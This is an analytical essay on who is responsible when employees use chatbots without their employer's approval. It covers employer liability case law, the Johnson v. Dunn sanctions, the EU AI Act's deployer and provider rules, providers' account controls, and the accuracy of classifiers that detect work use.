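In the Victorian child-protection case, the regulator addressed its order to the department, although one worker had written the court report with ChatGPT. The organisation usually answers to the regulator and compensates anyone harmed, whether or not it had forbidden the chatbot. The employee risks dismissal and, in a licensed profession, the loss of their licence. A ban gives the organisation some protection, but mainly if it enforced the ban and had no reason to think staff were ignoring it.

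American health privacy law treats these consequences separately. Suppose the doctor with the discharge letter used a personal ChatGPT account against the hospital's rules. The federal health department can fine the hospital for violations its staff commit within the scope of their work. The hospital must also have and apply penalties for staff who break its privacy rules. Even if the hospital is fined and the doctor is disciplined, the patient may receive nothing, because HIPAA gives patients no right to sue and compensation requires a claim under state law.

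### When an employer pays for a forbidden act

In common-law countries, an employer has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Banning the conduct doesn't necessarily change this. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus despite the company's written orders not to. The English court held the company liable because the driver was still doing the company's work, though in a forbidden way. A doctor who uses a forbidden chatbot to shorten a letter is in much the same position, since writing the letter is part of the job.

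An employer may not be liable if the employee acts for private reasons. An auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Morrisons was not liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company and not doing its business. American courts broadly ask whether the employee meant, at least in part, to serve the employer. Most unsanctioned chatbot use would easily meet that test, because people do it to finish their work faster.

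The injured person still has to prove a wrong and the damage it caused. A patient harmed because the letter left out a drug could sue for carelessness and win without learning about the chatbot. A patient whose details went to OpenAI but no further may struggle to show any damage.

In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice also refused to let a company avoid paying compensation under the GDPR simply by saying that an employee had disobeyed instructions. The German legal publisher juris had kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected to it. The court held that juris would have to prove that no breach of its own duties had caused the damage. An employee who takes data for purely private purposes can become legally responsible for it instead, but that describes the Morrisons auditor better than it does the doctor.

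### Can an employer rely on a ban it knows staff ignore?

Employers can also be at fault themselves, for supervising badly. *FINRA's GenAI Playbook*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, points broker-dealers to Rule 3110, FINRA's supervision rule, and warns that they "remain fully accountable for the outcomes" of AI tools. It lists employees' unauthorised use of consumer tools among the risks, though most of its advice concerns tools that broker-dealers have chosen to adopt.

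Under US securities law, firms and managers have a defence against a charge of failing to supervise if they meet two conditions. They must have procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable. They must also have carried out their own duties under those procedures without reasonable cause to believe that staff were not complying. The defence therefore fails if a firm bans chatbots but has no system for enforcing the ban, or if managers know that staff are ignoring it.

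Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a supervising lawyer is similarly responsible for a colleague's misconduct if the supervisor ordered or ratified it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and took no reasonable action. So a partner who sees a client's memo in an associate's ChatGPT window can't just rely on the firm's policy.

This situation is probably common, because managers or colleagues often knew about the use in both the Australian study and PagerDuty's survey. After a first discovery, an employer can fairly say that it knew about chatbot use in general but not that this doctor would upload this letter, though that is hard to accept after the tenth. Choosing not to find out is no safer, because duties to supervise usually cover what a reasonable employer would have found out. A hospital that discovers forbidden use, talks to the staff involved and gives them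 an approved tool should have a much better defence than one that emails everyone the policy again.

Tolerating the practice also makes discipline harder. In many countries, a tribunal reviewing a dismissal will ask whether the employer enforced the rule consistently. A hospital whose executives use the same chatbot would struggle to justify dismissing a nurse for using it.

A ban can count against the employee even where it does little for the employer, as happened with the broker-dealer Arete's policy against texting.

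### How an Alabama judge divided the blame

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama ruled in detail on a lawyer's breach of his firm's chatbot policy. The firm, Butler Snow, was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. Two of its motions contained five false citations from ChatGPT. Since June 2023, the firm had required lawyers to get written permission from a practice group leader before using such tools for research, and to check the results by traditional methods. Matthew Reeves, a partner, used ChatGPT without getting permission or doing these checks.

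| Person or organisation | Part in the two motions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Reeves, partner | Added the ChatGPT citations without checking them | Public reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the state bar |
| William Cranford, a lawyer whom Reeves supervised | Signed and filed both motions without checking the additions; did not know about ChatGPT | The same |
| William Lunsford, partner and practice group leader | Let his name appear on both, skimmed one; did not know about ChatGPT | The same |
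| Two other lawyers, each named on one motion | None | No sanction |
| Butler Snow | Had a policy and had repeatedly warned its lawyers | No sanction |
| The client | None | No sanction |

Judge Anna Manasco punished Cranford and Lunsford as severely as Reeves, although neither knew where the citations came from. Both had put their names to motions that nobody had checked. The firm's policy made matters worse for Reeves. He had ignored so many specific warnings that Manasco called his conduct "recklessness in the extreme".

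The same policy was a defence for Butler Snow. Manasco found that the firm had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct and had responded well afterwards. In its filing, Butler Snow called the events unacceptable and admitted that its lawyers had used AI improperly. It then paid another law firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and that firm found no further fabrications.

However, Butler Snow escaped punishment partly for a procedural reason. Rule 11, which covers most papers that lawyers file in federal court, makes a firm jointly responsible for a violation by its partner or employee unless there are exceptional circumstances. But it doesn't apply to discovery motions, which deal with the exchange of evidence, and both motions in this case were of that kind. Manasco therefore used the court's inherent power to punish misconduct. This required bad faith or something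 close to it, and she looked for it in the firm's own conduct. If the citations had been in an ordinary motion, a good policy might not have been enough to protect the firm.

The case also didn't test a ban that the firm knew its lawyers were ignoring. Reeves told the court that he had used ChatGPT for other work, such as looking up a witness's background. Lunsford, who could have given permission under the policy, said he had never received a request. The policy was almost two years old by then, so either his group had no use for these tools or people who wanted them didn't ask. A firm that never gets a request should probably find out which explanation is true.

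Manasco required the three lawyers to send her order to their clients, opposing counsel and the judge in each of their pending cases, and to every lawyer at their firm. She did not fine them, because she considered fines too weak a deterrent. She also did not order them to pay the prisoner, whose own lawyers had found the false citations.

### Two federal judges and their staff

In 2025, federal judges Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes orders that misquoted state law, mentioned people who weren't in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

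Neals's order is a case of unsanctioned use. A law school intern used ChatGPT "without authorization, without disclosure" and against the policies of both the judge's chambers and the law school, according to the letter that FedScoop quotes. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Neals responded by banning staff from using AI in research and drafting. By his own account, policy already forbade what the intern did, so the new ban will help only if somebody checks that staff follow it.

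Wingate's explanation mainly concerned a failure of review. In his letter to Charles Grassley, the Senate committee's chairman, he wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a restraining order issued on July 20, 2025. An early draft then went onto the court's docket without the usual checks by several people, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Wingate called this a mistake and said the draft should never have been docketed.

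Grassley accepted these explanations but didn't think they excused the judges. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley calls on the federal judiciary to formally regulate AI use*, he argues that judges can't blame their staff for a bad order any more than lawyers can blame a paralegal for a bad brief. This seems right, since an intern has no power to issue a court order and the parties had to rely on the judge to read it. But the Alabama lawyers had to defend themselves at a sanctions hearing, while the judges explained themselves in letters to a senator.

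### Is the employer the deployer under the EU's AI Act?

Suppose a recruiter at a European bank pastes 40 CVs into a personal ChatGPT account, against the bank's rules, and asks for the ten best candidates. The AI Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) points out that this use can remain high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. The deployer of a high-risk system has to arrange human oversight, among other duties. The bank is the deployer only if the recruiter used ChatGPT "under its authority".

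The best guide to what "authority" means here is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Under the guidelines, having authority over a system means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how people actually use it. The deployer doesn't need technical control, as long as it decides what the system is for and how to use it.

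On one reading, the bank is the deployer, because the recruiter was doing the bank's work and the bank will choose its staff from the resulting list. The Commission says that professional deployers' transparency duties cover anyone who uses a system on their behalf or under their authority. TechRadar's *Shadow AI is a security problem* takes this strict view and warns that screening CVs with an unapproved consumer tool could expose an employer to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

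The opposite reading is that the bank decided against deploying ChatGPT for recruitment. The law firm Freshfields says it is unclear whether employers are deployers when staff use free tools in a browser. Employers who only allow or tolerate this may lack the authority needed to count as deployers, though that could change if the tools become integral to the work. An outright ban strengthens the employer's argument. Crowell & Moring's *Employer AI literacy obligations under the EU AI Act* also accepts that an organisation may not formally be the deployer of its employees' consumer tools, but says it must still make those employees aware of the risks.

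If the bank isn't the deployer, the recruiter might be. The Act's definition includes individuals and exempts only personal, non-professional use, and sorting applications for a bank is plainly professional. Under the European Commission's 2026 guidelines, employees are not separate deployers if they act under their employer's instructions and control. The equivalent passage in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) refers to employees who act "within the procedures" of the organisation. A recruiter who breaks the rules fits neither description well. Yet it would be strange to give one employee duties designed for organisations, such as assigning trained people to oversee the system.

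The answer should probably depend on what the bank knew. If managers know how the recruiter produces the lists and keep hiring from them, they have in effect chosen that method. The bank's claim that it never exercised authority is much stronger if the recruiter hides the method. Freshfields's reading would also reward employers for ignoring unapproved use, because a bank that approved a tool and supervised its use would take on duties that a bank that merely tolerated it would avoid. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

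### Can a prompt turn a user into a provider?

Article 25(1)(c) could make the bank or the recruiter a provider, with much heavier duties than a deployer's. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer or other third party counts as the provider of a high-risk system if they "modify the intended purpose" of a system so that it becomes high-risk. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems. A provider's duties include technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

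On a broad reading, the recruiter modified ChatGPT's intended purpose by using it to select candidates. But the Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguishes this from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. On this narrower reading, a recruiter who ignores OpenAI's instructions has misused ChatGPT without modifying its intended purpose.

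The narrow reading is incomplete because Article 25 explicitly includes deployers among those who can change a system's purpose. A sensible line is between asking a question and building something. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs as an example of a provider. If the recruiter saved instructions as a reusable CV-sorting assistant and shared it with colleagues, the assistant would look more like a new system with its own purpose than a single prompt does.

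ChatGPT might also be high-risk already. According to the Commission's draft, a general-purpose system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for all kinds of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough to exclude these uses if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. If ChatGPT is high-risk on this basis, OpenAI would be the provider of a high-risk system, and Article 25(1)(c) could not apply to the recruiter, because it covers only systems not already classified as high-risk.

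When someone else turns a company's system into a high-risk one, the company normally has to help the new provider, for instance with documentation. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should change its system in this way. So if OpenAI did exclude such uses clearly, the broad reading would require the bank to document and assess ChatGPT without OpenAI's help, because of one employee's prompt. The bank could hardly do so, which is a good reason to doubt that lawmakers meant the rule to cover a single prompt. The Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 when it published the draft in May 2026.

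### When the AI Act's duties apply

The recruiter's prompt cannot lead to a fine under any of these rules today, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. The amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers AI used in employment, education and credit assessment.

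| Applies from | Duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibited practices; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems that stand alone, including those for recruitment and credit |
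| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems that are part of regulated products |

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the December 2026 changes. The literacy duty remains in a milder form. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), providers and deployers must still take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

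The dispute about deployers already matters because of the prohibitions. An employer may not use AI to infer its employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. If a team leader broke the employer's rules by uploading meeting recordings to a chatbot and asking which colleagues seemed resentful, someone would have to answer for a prohibited use. The Commission's guidance doesn't settle whether that would be the employer. The delay also doesn't permit the bank to sort applicants by chatbot, because data protection and discrimination law apply in full.

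### What providers' terms leave to the user

OpenAI's terms for individual accounts have for several years made users responsible for checking the chatbot's answers before relying on them or passing them on. The terms also forbid using output about a person to make decisions that have a legal or material effect on that person, such as employment, credit and medical decisions. The recruiter therefore broke OpenAI's rules as well as the bank's. A doctor who only shortened a letter probably didn't break the rule on decisions, but still had to check that the medication list was complete.

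Such clauses do not relieve the employer of responsibility. The Commission's 2025 guidelines explain that the ban on inferring emotions at work applies to an employer even if the provider's terms exclude that use. Under the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the clauses may not fully protect the provider either if it advertises uses it forbids in the small print.

Personal accounts make it harder to recover money from the provider. OpenAI's US terms have long limited most claims to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For a doctor with a free account, that is $100. The contract is also between OpenAI and the doctor, so a hospital that has paid a patient compensation normally can't claim under it. The hospital could instead have negotiated its own contract for a managed account, with confidentiality and liability terms it could enforce.

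## What can chatbot providers detect, and what do they already tell employers?

Chatbot providers receive every prompt, so they can detect far more about work on personal accounts than most employers can, but they tell employers very little of it. An employer with an enterprise plan can ask the provider to refuse personal accounts on the employer's network, and can sometimes get a list of accounts opened with its email addresses. Neither arrangement would alert a hospital if a doctor shortened a discharge letter on a private phone, using an account under a private email address.

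### Refusing personal accounts on the employer's network

A tenant restriction blocks personal accounts on an employer's network but leaves approved accounts working. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* explains the procedure for Claude. The employer looks up the identification number of its Claude organisation and enters it in its web proxy. The proxy decrypts each request to Claude, adds a line named "anthropic-allowed-org-ids" that contains the number, and sends the request on. Anthropic then checks whether the account belongs to a listed organisation. If an employee is using a personal account, Anthropic refuses the request with the message "Access restricted by network policy. Contact IT Administrator."

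Anthropic tells administrators to make the proxy overwrite any such line already in the request. Otherwise, an employee with some technical skill could presumably add one that lists a different organisation.

OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a similar method, in which the proxy adds a line named "ChatGPT-Allowed-Workspace-Id". If a doctor has both a personal workspace and the hospital's, ChatGPT removes the personal one from the choices without showing an error message. Only someone with no approved workspace sees a refusal.

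OpenAI's method needs two additions to work properly. People can use ChatGPT without logging in, which leaves no account to check, so the employer has to block the web addresses for logged-out use separately. The desktop and phone apps accept only certain security certificates, to prevent interception. The proxy has to intercept the traffic, so the employer must install its own certificates on every device, which it can do only on devices it manages. It could instead block the apps' addresses on its network, but that would also block the approved accounts.

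When a provider refuses a request, it has received both the personal account's login and the employer's identification number, so it could record that the account was used on the employer's network. Neither company describes passing such a record to the employer. Anthropic lists "complete visibility into access attempts" among the benefits of the restriction but mentions no report to administrators, so the visibility may come from the proxy's own logs. A refused request is also weak evidence of unsanctioned use, because it may have been unrelated to work.

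Tenant restrictions require the employer to decrypt staff traffic. European regulators have criticised employers for doing this to monitor everything, but tenant restrictions require the proxy to decrypt only traffic to the chatbot, so they should be easier to justify.

### Claiming accounts opened with a work address

Domain claiming lets an employer find and close personal accounts that staff opened with their work email addresses. Anthropic offers it only to Enterprise plan customers, according to *Claim and migrate accounts on your domain*. The employer proves that it owns the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, by changing the domain's settings. Its administrators can then see and export a list of every personal Claude account on that domain, with each account's email address, plan type, creation date and date of last activity.

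The list doesn't include any chats. It might show that a doctor opened a free account in March and used it yesterday, but not whether the doctor used it to shorten patients' letters or plan a holiday. But it gives the hospital the names of people to ask.

To claim the accounts, the employer must also require staff to log in through its own sign-on system, and then turn on a setting that it can't reverse. Anthropic notifies the affected users by email and with a banner in Claude, and they have 30 days to choose between moving most of their data into the employer's workspace and starting afresh. Anthropic deletes the personal account whichever they choose, and also if they make no choice.

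Employees who have entered confidential information have a good reason to start afresh because, according to Anthropic's *Respond to an Enterprise domain claim on your Claude account*, the employer can access any chats they move. If they start afresh, they can download a copy of their data, but without the original files they uploaded.

Many hospitals couldn't let employees choose between moving their data and starting afresh because, according to Anthropic, nobody can move data into an organisation that has turned on its HIPAA compliance settings. The hospital can still claim its domain, but its employees can only start afresh. It would therefore learn which of its doctors had personal accounts and then trigger the deletion of chats it might need to investigate. A hospital that suspects a disclosure should question the account holders before it starts the claim.

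OpenAI's arrangements depend more on employees disclosing their accounts. OpenAI's *Onboarding employees with existing ChatGPT accounts* advises administrators to ask staff whether they already use ChatGPT with a company email address, and doesn't mention a list like Anthropic's. OpenAI's privacy policy does allow it to tell an employer that such an account exists, so employers may be able to find out from OpenAI instead.

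An employee who joins the employer's ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu workspace may have to give up a personal workspace if the account uses an email address on the employer's verified domain. The employee then has seven days to move the data into the company workspace, or to export it and deactivate the personal one. Verifying the domain doesn't trigger this deadline for employees who haven't joined, so they can keep using their personal workspaces. On the cheaper Business plan, administrators can't require anyone to merge or delete a personal workspace.

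OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns more broadly that if an organisation claims or verifies the domain of a user-managed account, its administrator may gain access to the account's data. An employee who read both pages could reasonably be unsure when an employer could see old chats.

Employees with two accounts can stay signed in to both and switch between them in the same app. Switching doesn't move any chats, so work done in the wrong account stays there. Owners of an Enterprise workspace can turn account switching off, which removes one easy way to use the wrong account by mistake.

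### How Dropbox and Microsoft handle personal accounts

Personal accounts under work addresses were a problem for file-storage companies too. Dropbox's *Domain insights and account capture* explains that Enterprise administrators can see how many people have personal accounts with addresses on the company's domain, and can make them either move the account into the company's team or change its email address. An employee who switches to a private address keeps the account and its files, so the administrator's count falls by one even though any work files in the account are still outside the company's control.

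Microsoft has been more permissive with its Copilot assistant. Since 2025, it has let people use a personal Copilot subscription on work documents in programs such as Word, even if their employer hasn't bought them a Copilot licence. The work account's permissions still govern access to the file, and administrators can switch the option off. An employer that has never looked at this setting may have allowed the practice without deciding to, which makes it hard to say whether the use is unsanctioned.

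### Stopping a personal account from opening a work mailbox

Chatbots can also connect directly to other services, such as email and shared files. An employee could link a work Gmail account to a personal Claude account, and Claude could then search the mailbox without the employee pasting anything. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* describes how an Enterprise customer can prevent this. When someone tries to link a mailbox, the mail service gives Anthropic the mailbox's address. Anthropic blocks the connection if the address is on the employer's verified domain and the Claude account is outside the employer's organisation.

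This control works even if the Claude account uses a private email address, and it doesn't depend on the employer's network, so it should also work on a private phone. It covers 21 services, including Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Drive, but no patient-record systems.

When a connection is refused, Anthropic knows which personal account the user tried to connect and to which employer's mailbox. This is much better evidence of unsanctioned use than a login on the office network. But only the user sees a message, and Anthropic says the setting "doesn't notify admins."

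The restriction applies only to new connections, so mailboxes that are already linked stay linked. If a service doesn't share the account's identity, Anthropic allows the connection. Anthropic calls the setting a safeguard against accidents, not a control against deliberate transfers. An employee can still copy an email into the chat by hand.

### Whom these controls miss

| Control | What the employer learns from the provider | Account with a private email address | Private phone on a mobile connection |
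|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant restriction, Claude and ChatGPT | No report described | Blocked on the employer's network | No effect |
| Domain claiming, Claude | Address, plan, creation date and last active date | No effect | Works if the account has a work address |
| Account migration, ChatGPT | No list described; content that employees move | No effect | Works if the account has a work address and the employee has joined the workspace |
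| Connector restriction, Claude | Nothing | Blocks links to covered work services | Blocks links to covered work services |
| Account capture, Dropbox | Number of personal accounts | No effect | Works if the account has a work address |

Domain claiming could cover only the personal subscriptions opened with a work address. Akamai's browser data suggest that these account for about one in seven conversations outside managed accounts, or closer to one in four if its ambiguous figures are read the other way. Counting use on private phones would lower both estimates, since people are presumably less likely to use a work address there.

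The controls an employer gets also depend on which provider it pays and for which plan. On Anthropic's cheaper Team plan, an employer can stop people from opening new personal accounts on its domain but can't claim existing ones. A hospital that buys ChatGPT Enterprise can't get a list of its doctors' personal Claude accounts unless it also buys Anthropic's Enterprise plan. A small medical practice that hasn't approved or paid for any chatbot gets none of these controls, even though its doctors have no managed account to use instead of a personal one.

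### Can a provider tell work messages from private ones?

Providers could also identify work use from the text of messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) showed that OpenAI can do this at a large scale. The researchers used a language model to classify messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts and found that the share unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% by the summer of 2025. Over a year, work messages more than tripled, while non-work messages grew eightfold.

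Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study, puts total traffic at more than 18 billion messages a week. If a little under 30% concerned work, that would be about five billion work messages a week on consumer accounts. Many of these must have come from freelancers, business owners and employees who had permission, so they can't all count as unsanctioned use.

OpenAI now publishes monthly data from a sample of 100,000 consumer messages and has released the exact instructions for its classifier. The classifier decides whether the user's latest message, read in light of the earlier ones, seems likely to be related to "doing some work/employment". The instructions include "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work.

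The second example shows why health care is hard to classify. A question about ice and pimples could come from a teenager or from a pharmacist with a customer at the counter. A request to shorten a discharge letter could come from the patient or from the doctor who wrote it, and the model would have to use the rest of the conversation to guess which.

Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work share of ChatGPT use continued to fall through December 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that the split between work and other use in the first quarter of 2026 was in line with past trends. "Health-related documentation" was among the fastest-growing work tasks on consumer accounts. Some of it probably comes from hospital staff, but OpenAI doesn't report who sent the messages or whether they had permission.

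A falling work share could mean that employees are moving to managed accounts, or that private use is growing faster than work use. The consumer data can't show which, because they leave out enterprise accounts. The newest release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, runs to September 2026 and also leaves them out.

OpenAI's researchers did not read the messages, and the published figures include random noise. The noise follows a method called differential privacy, which protects users in the sample by ensuring that adding or removing any single message barely affects what the data reveal. But OpenAI's classifier labels each sampled message as work or not before OpenAI adds the noise. OpenAI could technically apply the same classifier to a named person's account, and only the company's policy and the law protect that person.

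### How accurate are the labels?

Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers on messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Thoughtful Technologist criticises the test because it used only 149 conversations and the human annotators often disagreed. If people can't agree on whether a message is about work, nobody can say for certain that a classifier mislabelled it.

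A sample of 149 is also too small to measure error rates precisely. If 50 of the conversations concerned work and the model recognised 45, its success rate in the test would be 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. This uncertainty matters a lot for a decision about one employee, though little for an estimate that most messages are private.

WildChat may be a poor stand-in for ordinary accounts as well. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that people whose chats appear in such public collections chose an unusual interface and tend to be technical. The two researchers instead paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. Software removed names and contact details before the upload.

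They used a method developed by Anthropic to sort these conversations into work, coursework and personal use. It agreed with human labels in 88% of the cases they checked. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82. That is good enough for studying how people use chatbots, but the most common error, in 15 cases out of 194, was to label personal conversations as work, which would raise false alarms in a system for catching unsanctioned use.

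Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each of the four countries, and coursework was about as common as work. The participants all did paid online micro-work and many were students, so the results are weak evidence about hospital or bank employees.

Anthropic introduced the three categories of work, personal use and coursework in a report on Claude conversations from November 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). It labels conversations by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November and February, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. This leaves about 46% for work in both months.

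Work makes up a much larger share of use on Claude than on consumer ChatGPT, but the figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations, so a long private chat counts for more in OpenAI's data. OpenAI's classifier also has no separate category for coursework. Some of the gap is probably real, since the two products attract different users.

Anthropic has since increased its sampling rate, and its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) can show hourly patterns. The time of day could help identify work in an office that closes at six, but it would be much less useful in a hospital, where a nurse who sends a message at three in the morning may be on or off duty.

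### Linking accounts to occupations

To single out unsanctioned use in a regulated sector, a provider would also need to know the user's occupation. Chatterji and colleagues matched ChatGPT users' messages to their occupations in a protected system that returned only aggregate results and withheld those based on too few people. They found that work use was more common among educated people in highly paid professions, but they did not identify individual lawyers or doctors who used ChatGPT for work.

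In July 2026, OpenAI published *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), which analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages from the individual ChatGPT accounts of American users. The researchers knew these users' occupations because the same people had given their department and role when they signed up for ChatGPT Business, a managed product. The users included people in law and finance.

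OpenAI can therefore link a person's managed account to the same person's work on an individual one. If an employer has approved only the managed account, work on the individual one is the kind of unsanctioned use that employers find hardest to see. Chin and Richmond published only aggregate results, and their analysis doesn't show that any employer objected. Some of the users may have owned the business. But these employers were on the Business plan, where administrators can't make staff give up a personal workspace.

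Without the sign-up details, the messages would have been a poor guide to users' occupations. Only 21.8% concerned tasks typical of the user's own occupation. Another 61.5% were generic tasks such as writing emails, and 16.8% belonged to some other occupation. Among legal staff, 56% of the messages that weren't generic concerned another occupation's tasks. A provider that searched for legal questions to find lawyers would miss much of what lawyers use the chatbot for and pick up many people who aren't lawyers. Chin and Richmond left out health care tasks, so their results don't show how well such a search would work for doctors.

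OpenAI has better information about managed accounts. For *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), it linked job titles from employers' records to 17.4 million messages at 1,764 organisations. Many users still had no usable job title, and the study excluded personal accounts.

### Doctors who identify themselves

A provider can verify people's occupation when they sign up for a professional product. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Clinicians free to individual US clinicians. To use it, a doctor must give a National Provider Identifier, the number that US health insurers use for billing, and pass a medical licence check. Clinicians can sign up with an existing ChatGPT account, so an account that a doctor has used for years can become linked to a verified licence.

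OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026 and plans to extend it to other countries and groups. The company says clinicians' use of ChatGPT more than doubled in a year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*.

The identifier could also help identify a doctor's employer, because the US government's public register lists a practice address for each number. But the address may be out of date, and many doctors work in several places. Even if OpenAI identified the right hospital, it wouldn't know whether the hospital had approved the account, since some hospitals may encourage their doctors to sign up and others may forbid it.

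### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a provider wants to flag people who break their employer's rules. It has 1,000,000 users, and 2% of them, or 20,000, are breaking a rule. Its classifier flags 95% of the rule-breakers and clears 95% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the accuracy is higher than in the tests described above.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
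| Breaking an employer's rule | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Not breaking a rule | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 68,000 | 932,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 28% of the flags are right (19,000 out of 68,000). The classifier has the same error rate for both groups, but people who haven't broken a rule outnumber those who have by 49 to 1, so most of the flags are for people who haven't broken a rule. If the classifier were right 88% of the time for each group, the overall accuracy Roy Chowdhury and Garimella measured for a simpler task, only 13% of the flags would be right.

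A more accurate classifier would help. If it wrongly flagged 1% instead of 5% of the people who follow the rules, two-thirds of its flags would be correct. It would still wrongly flag about 9,800 people, and if the provider notified employers, some of those people could face questions about private conversations.

The problem gets worse if the provider checks every message separately. With a 5% error rate per message and independent errors, someone who sends 20 entirely private messages has a 64% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.95²⁰). In practice, errors probably cluster around certain people and topics, so fewer users would be flagged. A nurse who often asks about her own illness might be flagged repeatedly. The provider could wait for several flags before acting, but it would then miss a doctor who pastes in a single letter.

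Even this example assumes that a classifier can detect rule-breaking, whereas existing classifiers only detect work. Suppose 300,000 of a provider's million users did some work on their personal accounts, and 20,000 of those were breaking a rule. A perfect detector of work would flag all 300,000, so only one in 15 flagged users would be breaking a rule.

This is because messages don't usually show whether the employer has approved the use. An employee might mention a ban, but few people would have a reason to explain their employer's policy to a chatbot. The messages can also stay the same when the policy changes. If a hospital approves personal accounts on Monday, a doctor's request to shorten a letter on Tuesday looks the same as one from the week before.

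Tenant restrictions and domain claiming avoid this problem because the employer tells the provider which accounts it doesn't want, either by listing its approved workspaces or by claiming its domain. When someone uses an account under a private email address on a private phone, the provider usually doesn't have this information and may not know who the employer is. A hospital doctor and a doctor in solo practice could paste in the same letter with the same instructions, and only the hospital's policy would make one of them an unsanctioned user.

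## Should providers have to detect or signal such use?

There is a good case for requiring chatbot providers to warn users who paste in confidential records, and a fair case for requiring them to tell employers how many personal accounts are registered under the employers' email domains. The case for reporting individual employees is much weaker, and US federal law would probably forbid most such reports. No regulator, scholar, union or provider seems to have proposed a general duty to detect or signal unsanctioned work use, so most of the relevant arguments come from debates about violence, child abuse and money laundering.

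### The case for a duty

A supporter could argue that providers should have to tell somebody what they find, because they hold the only full record of the chat, employers can't see private devices, and providers profit from the use and already scan chats for other kinds of misuse.

The claim about records is mostly right for personal accounts, although the employee also has a copy until someone deletes it. But a chat rarely shows how far the doctor relied on the answer, so a provider is much better placed to notice leaked patient data than harm to a patient from a wrong answer.

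The fact that employers can't see private phones doesn't show that chatbot providers should report what happens on them. If a doctor photographs a hospital screen and sends the picture to a chatbot, the phone's maker and the mobile carrier also handle it, and nobody expects them to tell the hospital. When brokers texted clients privately, American regulators fined the brokers' firms and took no action against the messaging companies.

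Providers make money from personal accounts. In the United States, OpenAI shows advertisements to users of its Free and Go plans, and it may train its models on their chats unless they opt out. Employers also benefit when a chatbot cuts the time an employee spends on a letter from twenty minutes to five. The providers' profit is a better reason to make them pay for safeguards than to make them report anyone.

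The most persuasive argument for requiring providers to detect or signal unsanctioned use is that they already scan for child abuse images. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic made 12,614 reports through hash matching, which compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and 2,018 through a classifier that looks for new ones. The comparison is imperfect because such images are illegal whoever uploads them, whereas whether a doctor may paste in a discharge letter depends on the hospital.

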